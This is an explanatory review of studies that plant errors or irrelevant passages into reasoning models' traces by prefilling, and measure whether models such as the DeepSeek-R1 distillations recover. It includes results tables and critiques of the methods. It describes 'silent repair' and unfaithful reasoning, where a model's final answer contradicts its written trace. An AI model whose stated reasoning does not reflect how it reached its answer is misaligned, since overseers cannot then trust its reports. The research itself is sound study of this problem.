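# Whether reasoning models detect and repair errors planted in their own reasoning traces

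## What it means to plant an error in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace. It often contains remarks that sound like a person checking a sum, such as "Wait, let me check", but it is hard to tell from reading them whether they have any effect. Researchers therefore put a mistake into a half-finished trace, let the model continue, and see whether it builds on the mistake or recovers from it.

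A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including the question and its own output. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model cannot erase anything, so a wrong line stays in place and influences every later token. The model often repeats the error, because later lines in most writing agree with earlier ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that after a model makes a false statement, the text that follows tends to agree with it. But the question and what the model learned about arithmetic in training also influence the next token, and they can make "wait, that's wrong" a likely continuation.

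### Where the traces come from

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes its trace between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its final answer. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how a forerunner called R1-Zero learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each maths or coding problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the better-scoring attempts more probable. The score combined equally weighted rewards for the final answer and for keeping to the format, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning steps.

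During training the traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also lists "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering something. But training did not directly reward finding mistakes. The model was not penalized for writing "wait" without checking anything, as long as its answer was right, so a count of such words is weak evidence that it checks its reasoning.

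DeepSeek also produced smaller reasoning models by distillation. It fine-tuned existing models on the large model's output so that they learned to imitate its traces. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) counts such distilled models as reasoning models, and many of the planted-error experiments use them.

Experimenters plant errors by prefilling, which means writing the first part of the model's turn and having the model continue as if it had written that part itself. To plant an error in a reasoning trace, they write the opening marker and then the flawed text, but leave out the closing marker. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) stresses this omission because it gives the model room to recover before it has to answer. Most closed commercial models do not allow prefilling,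 as Tsui notes, so the evidence comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download.

### Why not study the model's own mistakes?

Collecting mistakes from ordinary output would be more natural, but there are few useful cases. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model answers correctly, its trace is usually correct throughout, and when it answers wrongly, the error usually persists to the end. On two sets of maths problems, a wrong trace followed by a right answer made up at most 1.9% of cases for any of the four models tested. That figure excludes mistakes that a model makes and fixes within the trace, since those traces end correctly. The paper observes only generally that such mistakes are rare. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for errors that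 models had corrected without comment, which found only cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

Finding the mistakes also takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge every step of traces that can run to thousands of words. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label each segment, and people then checked the labels.

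An experimenter who plants an error knows which line is wrong and how it should read, and can give the same error to many models. Tsui adds that when a model leaves its own error uncorrected, it may have failed to check or may lack the knowledge to correct it, and the second explanation is always plausible because the model made the mistake. With a planted error, the experimenter can establish separately that the model has that knowledge. The drawback is that the model might never have made the planted error itself.

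### One wrong sum, four outcomes

In an invented example, a baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15, and the model must work out how many remain. The correct working is 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 15 = 9. The experimenter opens the trace with "Three trays of 8 make 26 rolls" and lets the model continue.

| Outcome | How the trace continues | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | "26 − 15 = 11, so 11 rolls remain." | 11 |
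| Explicit repair | "Wait, 3 × 8 is 24, not 26. So 24 − 15 = 9." | 9 |
| Silent repair | "26 − 15 = 11, so 11 rolls remain." | 9 |
| Solving afresh without noticing | "Let me set this up. 8 + 8 + 8 − 15 = 9." | 9 |

Adoption and silent repair can have identical traces. They differ only after the closing marker, where in silent repair the model gives an answer that contradicts its trace. In the last row, the 26 remains in the trace, but the model has worked around it and might have written the same line if the first sum had been right.

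Three of the four outcomes end in 9. A researcher who looks only at final answers counts all three as recovery, although only explicit repair shows in writing that the model found the error. A model could also detect the error without recovering, for example by writing "Wait, 26 is wrong, 3 × 8 is 25" and answering 10. Final-answer accuracy therefore measures how often a model reaches the right answer despite a planted error, but not whether it noticed the error.

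Silent repair is the most ambiguous of the four. The model may have detected the error internally, ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing the answer, or recalled the answer from a public test set. Phan and colleagues tried to rule out the last two explanations by using newly written problems, hiding the question, and forcing answers to begin "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted each time.

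They also score the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer. In the baker's case, this distinguishes silent repair (11 in the trace, 9 in the answer) from the other outcomes. It does not distinguish explicit repair from solving the problem afresh, because both give 9 in the trace and in the answer. A person or program has to read the trace to tell those two apart.

Studies measure even basic recovery in several ways. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* compares accuracy with and without the planted text and treats the gap as the failure to recover. Von Recum and colleagues let the model continue eight times from the same altered trace and count a problem as robustly solved if at least five continuations end correctly. They also report results for thresholds of at least one and all eight. Lucky guesses can inflate any of these figures.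 In the maths problems von Recum and colleagues started from, the twenty most common answers covered 53% of responses, so they kept at most twenty problems for each distinct answer.

### How the experiments differ

The planted text ranges from one altered digit to a whole wrong line of thought. Von Recum and colleagues use a faulty reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. They also make harmless changes, such as paraphrasing, for comparison. An altered number tests recovery only if the solution uses it, because otherwise the model can reach the right answer without recovering from the error.

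An error's position matters because a later error has more correct work before it to contradict, and an error in the opening line has none. Von Recum and colleagues cut each trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, alter the step at the cut, and discard everything after it.

The text around the error can be written by the model being tested or by someone else. Von Recum and colleagues always have a model continue from its own trace, and they object that planting an opening the model didn't write is "less realistic and more similar to prompt attacks". But every model then continues from a different text, which makes the models harder to compare. Phan and colleagues avoid this by giving all the models the same text for each question, with one arithmetic error written by GPT-5. However, a model may treat an unfamiliar style of reasoning differently from its own.

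Researchers can also put the same wrong text in the user's message instead of the model's turn. Tsui tests both versions and uses the difference to measure how much less readily a model corrects an error that appears to be its own.

Finally, a failure to recover means little if the model could not have solved the problem without the planted error. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved without interference, 600 of them in mathematics. Tsui takes success on the user-message version as proof that the model has the knowledge. Strict filtering probably makes the models look somewhat better at recovering than they are, because a model can easily re-solve a problem it solves reliably without ever examining the planted line.

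### Before reasoning models

The technique predates reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether a model's stated reasoning influences its answer at all. The study tested an ordinary chat model, prompted to think step by step, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model computed 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

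If the answer changed, Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model was probably using its reasoning. They scored this dependence at 0.52 on algebra problems but only 0.07 on easy school science questions, which the model answered with 96% accuracy whether or not it reasoned. An unchanged answer on the easy questions was therefore no sign of self-correction, because the model hardly needed the text containing the mistake.

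In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often models recover from a planted error and still reach the right answer. They took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for maths word problems, changed a number, and checked by hand that the change would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through. The models recovered more often from obvious errors. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems, adding 101 to a number instead of 1 raised recovery from 79% to 98% for GPT-4, from 68% to 90% for Claude 3 Opus and from 32% to 79% for Llama 3.

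GPT-4 recovered less often when the error was repeated. On GSM8K, it recovered in 95% of cases where the altered number had already appeared correctly earlier in the text, and in 79% where the number was a newly calculated result. When the wrong result appeared twice, it recovered in 26%.

Three annotators also judged how each recovery came about. With the small errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 visibly corrected the error in 51% of all responses. Claude 3 Opus did so in under 3%, although it reached the right answer in 68%. Yee and colleagues call visible corrections "faithful" recoveries, and they include cases where the model redoes the calculation or states the right number without remarking that something was wrong. They conclude that whatever made faithful recovery more common made the other kind rarer, but their tables don't support this for every model. With larger errors, Llama 3's faithful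 recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 7%, and its other recoveries rose from 29% to 72%. The tables better support the narrower claim that the two kinds respond differently to the same change.

Separate studies in 2023 and 2024 asked models to review their finished answers, with mostly discouraging results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers through prompting alone, except on a few unusually suitable tasks. Several apparent successes had used the correct answers to decide when to revise, or had started from needlessly weak first attempts. Models could generally repair an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves. Tyen and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2024 using BIG-Bench Mistake, a test that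 requires a model to identify the first wrong step in a written solution. Models did poorly at this, though they could often fix an error when told where it was.

Those findings are dated and concern models without long reasoning. von Recum and colleagues ran the same test on newer models. In multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 located the error 44% of the time, compared with 90% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and 91% for OpenAI's o3. The improvement is uneven. On logical deduction, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 25%, below GPT-4's 41%. Models tested on BIG-Bench Mistake are also explicitly asked to find the wrong step, whereas models in a planted-error experiment are not told that there is an error.

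## Wrong lines of thought placed at the start of the trace

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (June 2025), Sohee Yang and colleagues began models' reasoning traces with a whole line of thought that did not answer the question, then scored the models' answers. They also showed the models the same passages outside the trace and asked whether each one was useful. The models usually recognized useless passages, except when a passage was a wrong solution to the right question. But they often continued from the same passages when these opened their own traces.

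### Four kinds of unhelpful opening

The examples in the table all come from one maths question. A polynomial p of degree 5 satisfies p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for every whole number n from 2 to 7, and the task is to find p(8). The answer is 3/56.

| Kind of passage | Where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fifteen texts that the researchers assembled from filler phrases | Announces that it will work step by step, then that it has the answer, without naming one |
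| Irrelevant | A trace for a different question | Works out what plants make by photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A trace for a slightly altered version of the question | Finds p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | A small model's failed attempt at the actual question | Concludes that p(8) = 1/9 |

The irrelevant passages were 1,590 traces by R1-Distill models, which are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers paired these traces at random with questions the traces did not address. For the misdirecting passages, OpenAI's o4-mini altered each question just enough to change its answer, and R1-Distill models then solved the altered versions. In a hand check of 50 altered questions, all 50 had a different answer from the original.

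The incorrect passages came from the smallest R1-Distill model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and makes many mistakes. It attempted each question five times, at a setting that makes its output more random. For each question, the researchers kept one attempt that ended in a wrong answer. They dropped questions the model got right all five times, which left 1,240 of the original 2,064.

Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting passages to the first 10%, 33% or 66%. They left the incorrect passages whole because a cut might have removed the mistake. In the version they published that November, they note that a passage cut at 10% often only summarizes its question and outlines a plan.

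The questions came from five standard test sets: ARC Challenge (1,172 multiple-choice questions in school science), GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science), MATH-500 (500 competition maths problems), AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks). The main results are averages over the five sets, so the 30 AIME problems together apparently carry the same weight as the 1,172 ARC questions.

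Most of the experiments used R1-Distill models with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers repeated some of the experiments on s1.1, a family of models fine-tuned to write reasoning traces, and on EXAONE Deep, a family that LG AI Research trained with reinforcement learning.

### Judging a passage and recovering from it

In the judging task, the model saw a question and a passage and had to answer yes or no. The prompt asked whether the passage solved the given question or a different one if the passage was irrelevant or misdirecting, and whether the solution was right if the passage was incorrect. The prompt also told the model not to solve the question itself, and the researchers prefilled the first words of its trace to keep it on task. The 7B model often solved the question anyway, which accounted for 89% of its errors on full-length irrelevant passages.

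Larger models judged the passages more accurately and were almost perfect on irrelevant ones. All the models did worst on incorrect passages. They were much better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, so they may tend to approve anything that addresses the right question. They were also rarely uncertain. On incorrect passages, models from 8B upwards gave the answer "no" a probability below 5% or at least 95% in nine cases out of ten.

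Yang and colleagues point out that the models were far better at solving these questions than at spotting wrong solutions to them. They infer that checking existing reasoning is harder for them than producing their own. That inference is shaky because the prompt ruled out the most reliable way to check a solution, which is to solve the question and compare answers.

In the recovery task, the model's own trace began with one of the same passages. Without a planted passage, every R1-Distill model averaged above 70%. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages lowered it most. The largest drop was 92% of a model's original accuracy, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%.

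### Checks that stay inside the wrong topic

Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70B model's traces that followed irrelevant openings cut at 10%, 30 in which the model succeeded and 30 in which it failed.

In 16 of the successes, the model wrote that it had been working on the wrong question. One trace reads: "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry. I must have misread it." In nine others, the model never returned to the question in its trace but solved it after the closing marker, while writing its answer. The remaining five were lucky guesses, for instance on multiple-choice questions. So in nearly half of the successes, the model did not repair the error in its trace.

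The nine cases count as silent repair, but they are less puzzling than a correct answer given without working, because the model shows its working in the answer. In an example from the published version, the 32B model was asked for the midpoint between (−5, 5) and (3, 7). The trace was about a Python function that finds the median of a list, but the model then answered the question correctly.

In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued the irrelevant passage's line of thought. In the other two, it returned to the question but made mistakes. Yet 29 of the 30 contained at least one "aha moment", a point where the model stops to reconsider. The model reconsidered steps within the line of thought it was following, but did not notice that it belonged to a different question.

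One of the 7B model's failures illustrates such a check. The question was to solve √(3x − 5) = 2, but the trace opened with the task of simplifying √242. The model arrived at 11√2, wrote "Let me double-check that", squared 11√2, got 242 and accepted the result. This check would have exposed an arithmetic error, but it could not expose that the model was solving the wrong problem, because the arithmetic was correct.

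The opening words of the planted passages probably did not discourage checking. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that traces beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently show more backtracking and verification, and do better on maths tests. All fifteen uninformative passages begin with one of those words, and so do the examples Yang and colleagues print of the other three kinds of passage.

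### Why larger models recovered less often

When the trace began with the first 10% of an irrelevant passage, the smallest R1-Distill model tested scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. This is surprising because the larger models solve more questions when nothing is inserted and are better at judging the same passages. Larger models also did no better, or did worse, in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families. The pattern weakened as the passages grew longer, and model size made little difference with full-length passages. In another test with harmful content, the smallest model in each family was again the least distracted.

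The R1-Distill models differ in base model as well as size, because DeepSeek built some on Alibaba's Qwen models and others on Meta's Llama. But two other model families show the same pattern, so the choice of base model is unlikely to explain all of it.

Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. They examined 66 MATH-500 problems that at least one of the 7B and 32B models had answered correctly within 3,000 tokens after a short irrelevant opening. The 7B model had recovered on 63 of them and the 32B model on 17. These counts are not general recovery rates, because the selection leaves out every problem on which both models failed. One problem asked how far a man ends up from his starting point after walking south, east and south again, and the planted opening was about particle decay.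 Only the 7B model returned to the walking problem.

Whenever either model returned to the question within its trace, the share of its attention on the user's message rose sharply, to at least about 20% in the 7B model and about 10% in the 32B model. In 41 of 52 such cases for the 7B model, the rise began before any words that showed a change of course. Most failures had no such peak (two of three for the 7B model and 38 of 49 for the 32B model). Yang and colleagues suggest that models may fail because they attend too little to the question, and that this happens more often in larger models.

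The evidence shows only that attention to the user's question correlates with recovery. A model writing about the question will attend to it anyway, so high attention could be part of recovering rather than its cause. The early rises in attention are more interesting because they suggest that the change of course begins before it is visible in the text. To establish a cause, the researchers would have had to alter the attention weights and check whether recovery changed, which they did not do.

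Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, offer a more concrete explanation. They tested 15 open models by interrupting each model's trace with "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for another question. The interruption came either at the start or after 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the model's own trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 maths questions that all 15 models had solved in eight attempts out of eight. In the last column, the inserted text follows the first paragraph of the model's original trace.

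| Model | Distraction at the start | Distraction at 60% | Distraction after the model's own first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (Qwen) | 44.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B (Qwen) | 48.5 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| R1-Distill 32B (Qwen) | 21.0 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.0 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

When the distraction came at the start of the trace, the 32B models did much worse than the smaller models in their families. When it came 60% of the way through, the 32B R1-Distill model was the best in its family, and the smallest Qwen3 model's lead over the largest shrank from 64.5 points to 17.5. Training may also contribute to the Qwen3 results, because the 32B model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and the two smaller ones through distillation.

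Li and Goyal noticed that models usually begin a trace by restating the question and rarely do substantial work there. They suspected that the restatement anchors the rest of the trace, and the last column supports this. One paragraph of the model's own text raised recovery from 21.0% to 74.5% in the 32B R1-Distill model, although it only repeated information from the user's message. Much of the larger models' trouble therefore seems to come from losing track of the question, and less of it from an inability to abandon a bad line of thought. However, both 32B models still recover less often than the smaller ones in that column.

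### Two attempts at a remedy

Yang and colleagues tried to prompt the models to recover. First they added a warning to the user's message that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes, and asked the model to look for them. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.05 and 0.02. This is less surprising given that nearly all the failures they had read by hand already contained some re-examination. The instruction also mentioned mistakes only in general. They did not test a reminder to reread the question, which would have been closer to what the models were failing to do.

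They then left the instruction out and added "But wait, let me think again." to the end of the planted passage. This raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 after incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 0.02 to 0.13 after the others. Even then, accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages was at most about half what the models scored without interference. The larger models still did no better than the smaller ones after short irrelevant openings.

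### How much the gap between judging and recovering means

Yang and colleagues conclude that models' ability to identify unhelpful thoughts does not carry over into recovering from them. They describe the models' self-checking as far from general "meta-cognitive" awareness, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

For incorrect passages, there is little support for the first conclusion. The models were also poor at judging those passages, so they had little ability to carry over to recovering from them. Both results could simply mean that the models often could not tell that the solution was wrong. The gap between judging and recovering is clear only for the other kinds of passage, and clearest for irrelevant ones, which the larger models identified almost every time.

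Even there, the two tasks differ in more than the position of the passage. The model was asked whether the passage solved a different question when judging it, but got no such hint when recovering from it. Part of the gap may therefore come from the hint, and the general instruction to look for mistakes does not rule this out.

A separate problem with the full-length passages is that the model may stop simply because the trace looks finished. Full incorrect or misdirecting passages often end with a boxed final answer, which in an ordinary trace usually comes shortly before the closing marker. Two results fit this explanation. The second remedy, "But wait, let me think again", reopens a finished trace, and it helped most after these passages. Accuracy also fell after the uninformative passages, which contain no wrong answer to adopt. All fifteen of them end by claiming to have found the answer,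 and five include a "Final Answer" heading.

But stopping early cannot explain everything, because full-length irrelevant passages also end with an answer, and the added sentence gained at most 0.13 there. The model may have rethought the irrelevant question instead of the one it was asked.

The incorrect passages are complete solutions written by a 1.5B model, and they cover only questions that this model got wrong at least once in five attempts. Only 146 of the 500 MATH-500 problems met this condition, and 779 of the 1,240 questions come from ARC Challenge. A 70B model would probably make different mistakes, so its trouble with these passages may be weak evidence of how it handles its own.

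Von Recum and colleagues object that such openings are not the model's own reasoning. For irrelevant text, at least, it seems to matter little which model wrote it. When Li and Goyal took the distracting text from five other models, average recovery across the five positions fell from 73.5% to 70.0% for the 7B R1-Distill model and from 69.8% to 66.1% for the 32B one.

The result for short irrelevant openings holds up best against these objections. These openings contain no final answer that would lead the model to stop, the larger models identify them easily when asked, and Li and Goyal found a similar weakness with different materials. However, the evidence comes only from open models of up to 70B parameters. The error is also unusual, because every step can be sound but address the wrong question. Models recover far more often from a single wrong step in their own otherwise correct reasoning.

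## One wrong step inserted partway through the model's own trace

In February 2026, von Recum and colleagues reported on a milder disturbance than a planted opening, which comes before the model has done any reasoning of its own. They let a model solve a problem, changed one step of its correct trace, deleted everything after that step, and had the same model continue. In mathematics, six of the nine models then reached the right answer at least 96% of the time, wherever the changed step was. Yang and colleagues had found large drops in accuracy after inserted openings, but the two experiments differ in several ways. It is also unclear how many of the changed steps were actually wrong.

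### How the experiment works

The mathematics problems come from the olympiad part of NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. The researchers started with 2,360 problems whose answers a program could read as numbers, dropped those that the full DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and gave the rest to every model in the study. They kept 600 that all the models solved. By the same rule, they kept 231 science problems at college and entrance-exam level and 326 logic problems, such as following seven objects through a series of swaps or judging whether an argument is valid.

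Reasoning models usually separate their steps with a blank line, so the researchers split each trace there. They defined a step's position as the number of characters up to the end of that step, divided by the length of the whole trace. To cut at 30%, they chose the step whose position was closest to 0.3. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90%, and made seven kinds of change at each, which gave 35 altered versions per trace. They sampled eight continuations of each version and counted the case as recovered if at least five were right. In total, they sampled about 2.9 million continuations across all models and subjects.

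The examples in the table come from one problem, which asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of that number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original.

| Change | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | Harmless | Writes the three-digit number as 500 + 10a + b |
| Paraphrase of everything up to the cut | Harmless | "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" becomes "To solve this problem, I need to" |
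| Random characters mixed into the step | Noise | The step becomes unreadable |
| Wikipedia paragraph | Noise | A passage on slavery and the US Constitution |
| Wrong step | Misleading | Sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number |
| False mathematical fact | Misleading | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 in front |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | Misleading | Starts to consider bias in machine learning |

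Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, wrote all the inserted text except the random characters and the Wikipedia paragraphs. For the wrong steps, it was told that it was an "evil mathematician" and asked for a next step that sounded plausible but was wrong.

The results tables cover five R1-Distill models (with 1.5, 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Nano 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B), EXAONE Deep 32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The paper's list of models has Phi-4-reasoning instead of the 32B R1-Distill model, without explanation.

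### Recovery by model and position

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers in mathematics when the cut came 10% or 90% of the way through the trace. These percentages appear to be calculated over individual continuations rather than by the five-out-of-eight rule, because the standard deviations printed beside them fit 4,800 trials, not 600.

| Model | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, 90% | False fact, 10% | False fact, 90% | Correct step, 10% | Correct step, 90% |
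|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (Qwen) | 81.6 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B (Qwen) | 96.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 97.4 | 99.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 91.7 | 99.0 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron Nano 8B | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill 14B (Qwen) | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 93.8 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
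| R1-Distill 32B (Qwen) | 97.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 |

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that larger models recover better and that early changes do more harm, but their figures support this only loosely. The 1.5B model is clearly the weakest, but size explains little among models of 7B and above. The 8B Nemotron model did better than the 32B R1-Distill model after an early wrong step, and the 14B Phi model did worse than the 7B R1-Distill model.

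The last two columns matter most for judging the effect of the error. Some continuations would fail even without an error in the trace, because a model does not always solve a problem it has solved before. The failure rate after an inserted correct step shows roughly how many. For the 1.5B model, accuracy was about three points lower after a wrong step than after a correct one. For the other eight models, the difference was at most 1.6 points at any position, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did slightly better after the wrong step. So the error itself did not cause most of the failures in the "wrong step" columns.

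The same comparison gives little evidence that the position effect comes from models noticing late errors more easily than early ones. From the 10% cut to the 90% cut, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 11.7 points after a wrong step and by 11.1 points after a correct one. A later cut leaves more correct work in place and less still to do, which helps whether or not the inserted step is wrong.

Scores in science were lower, mostly because the models solved those problems less reliably. QwQ-32B scored about 92% whether the inserted step was correct or wrong. Wrong steps most clearly hurt performance in logic, where the 1.5B model scored 8 to 13 points lower than after a correct step. The 7B model lost at most 2.6 points there.

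The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic traces, starting at the 30% cut, and let the model write one paragraph between each wrong step and the next. Going from one wrong step to five lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5B model, from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7B model and from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B.

All these traces were heading for the right answer before the cut. When a trace is already going wrong, position has the opposite effect. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on problems from the 2026 AIME competition, cut each at ten points and had the model continue sixteen times from each cut, with nothing inserted. In the traces it presents, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and most continuations from later cuts failed. Whether the preceding text is sound therefore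 matters more than how long it is.

### Were the wrong steps wrong?

The step the paper gives as an example of a wrong one is actually correct. If the original number is n, the inserted sentence amounts to 500 + n = 9n − 12, which matches the problem. Solving it gives n = 64, and 500 + 64 = 564 is 12 less than 9 × 64 = 576. A model that accepted this sentence without checking it would reach the right answer.

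One bad example does not show that the others were bad, but von Recum and colleagues describe checking only their paraphrases and their method for detecting doubt, not the wrong steps. They relied on the chat model to produce an error when asked. That is risky when the request also demands plausibility, because a model that has just read a mostly correct trace strongly tends to continue it correctly.

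The nearly equal scores after wrong and correct steps could therefore mean that the models repair almost every error, or that many of the inserted steps were harmless. A step can be harmless because it is correct, as in the example, or because the rest of the solution does not use it. By the 90% cut, the model has probably already reached the answer in many traces and is only checking it.

Some of the wrong steps must have done damage, since the 1.5B model lost so much accuracy in logic and repeated insertions made most models worse. The false fact in the example is also some reassurance, because it really is false and the 14B model rejected it with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" before returning to the problem. But a model can leave a false theorem unused more easily than a wrong sum, which usually feeds into the next line. Checking by hand that each of a random sample of the wrong steps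 would change the answer if the model carried it through would have resolved much of the doubt. Yee and colleagues made that check in 2024 for their altered numbers.

The problem set also favours recovery, especially in the larger models, because it contains only problems that even the 1.5B model could solve. It is unknown how many of the recoveries were explicit repairs. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations by whether they go around the altered step, correct it or build on it. But its printed examples come from Gemma 2 9B, which is not a reasoning model, and nobody seems to have sorted the nine reasoning models' continuations this way.

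### Doubt after the inserted step

When von Recum and colleagues read the continuations, they noticed that models often expressed doubt right after the inserted text. To measure this, they had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences indicated an error or irrelevant material in the earlier reasoning. It judged that 15.3% of sentences did so in unaltered traces. The share rose after every kind of change except paraphrasing, with the smallest rise after a correct step by another model and much larger rises after noise or misleading text. It returned to normal within about five sentences.

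Doubt does not always indicate an error, though. After the correct step in the example, the 14B model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. It had apparently reacted to something unfamiliar, checked it and found nothing wrong.

The labels are also noisy. They matched human judgements on 94% of 400 test sentences, but half of those sentences were machine-written variations on ten expressions of doubt, which made the test easy. When the researchers grouped the sentences labelled as doubtful, two of the ten largest groups consisted of ordinary mathematics, such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m".

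The paper calls doubt a central recovery mechanism. Its evidence is partly correlational, since traces that ended correctly contained slightly more doubt. In a more direct test, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the inserted text in the logic problems, which should help if models fail to repair wrong steps because they lack doubt. This raised the share of recovered cases by less than one percentage point after wrong steps and by at most about one point after false facts. Most models had little room to improve on these problems, so the test is weak evidence about whether doubt helps models repair such errors.

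When the same word followed the opening of an unrelated trace, it raised scores by 20.5 points at the 10% cut and by 6.6 to 10.9 points at later cuts. The models had more room to improve in this condition, and a prompt to reconsider seems to have brought many of them back to the question.

### A faithful paraphrase can do more harm than an error

In several models, paraphrasing the trace without changing its content lowered accuracy more than inserting a wrong step did. When the chat model rewrote only the first tenth of the trace, the 14B R1-Distill model's accuracy in mathematics was 81.3%, compared with 98.8% after a wrong step at the same place. The 32B R1-Distill model scored 83.2% after the same rewriting, and the Nemotron model scored 80.4%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE Deep were unaffected, scoring 99% or above.

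Some paraphrases lost information. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals and judged 93% of those in mathematics equivalent. Even if every faulty paraphrase had led to a wrong answer, that would explain less than half of the 14B model's loss.

Von Recum and colleagues blame the loss of expressed doubt. The rewriting removed remarks such as "Hmm, let me see", and the share of doubtful sentences fell to 6.8% in the rewritten part and was 7.6% in the continuation. The models continued in the more assertive style and usually stopped sooner, with traces about 60% shorter for the 7B, 8B and 14B R1-Distill models.

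This explanation is plausible but incomplete. QwQ-32B's traces also became 44% shorter, yet it lost no accuracy. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a paraphrase recovered at most three points. Besides changing the amount of doubt, the paraphrase replaces the typical style of a reasoning trace with that of an ordinary chat answer, which may lead some models to answer briefly. Separating the two explanations would require removing only the expressions of doubt.

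### What recovery costs

Models wrote longer traces after most changes. The researchers compared the length of each new trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original. The paper's summary mentions increases of more than 200%, but only the Wikipedia paragraphs lengthened traces that much on average.

Inserting a wrong step increased trace length by an average of 58% across the nine models, mostly because of one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its traces became about five times as long after nearly every kind of change, including the insertion of a correct step, so repairing errors cannot explain the extra length. Without this model, the average increase was 16% after a wrong step and 23% after a false fact, compared with 6% after a correct step. For most models, a local error therefore added roughly a tenth to a sixth of the original trace length beyond what a correct step added.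 The 1.5B model's traces grew more, by 32% after a wrong step and 66% after a false fact.

### Why inserted openings did so much more harm

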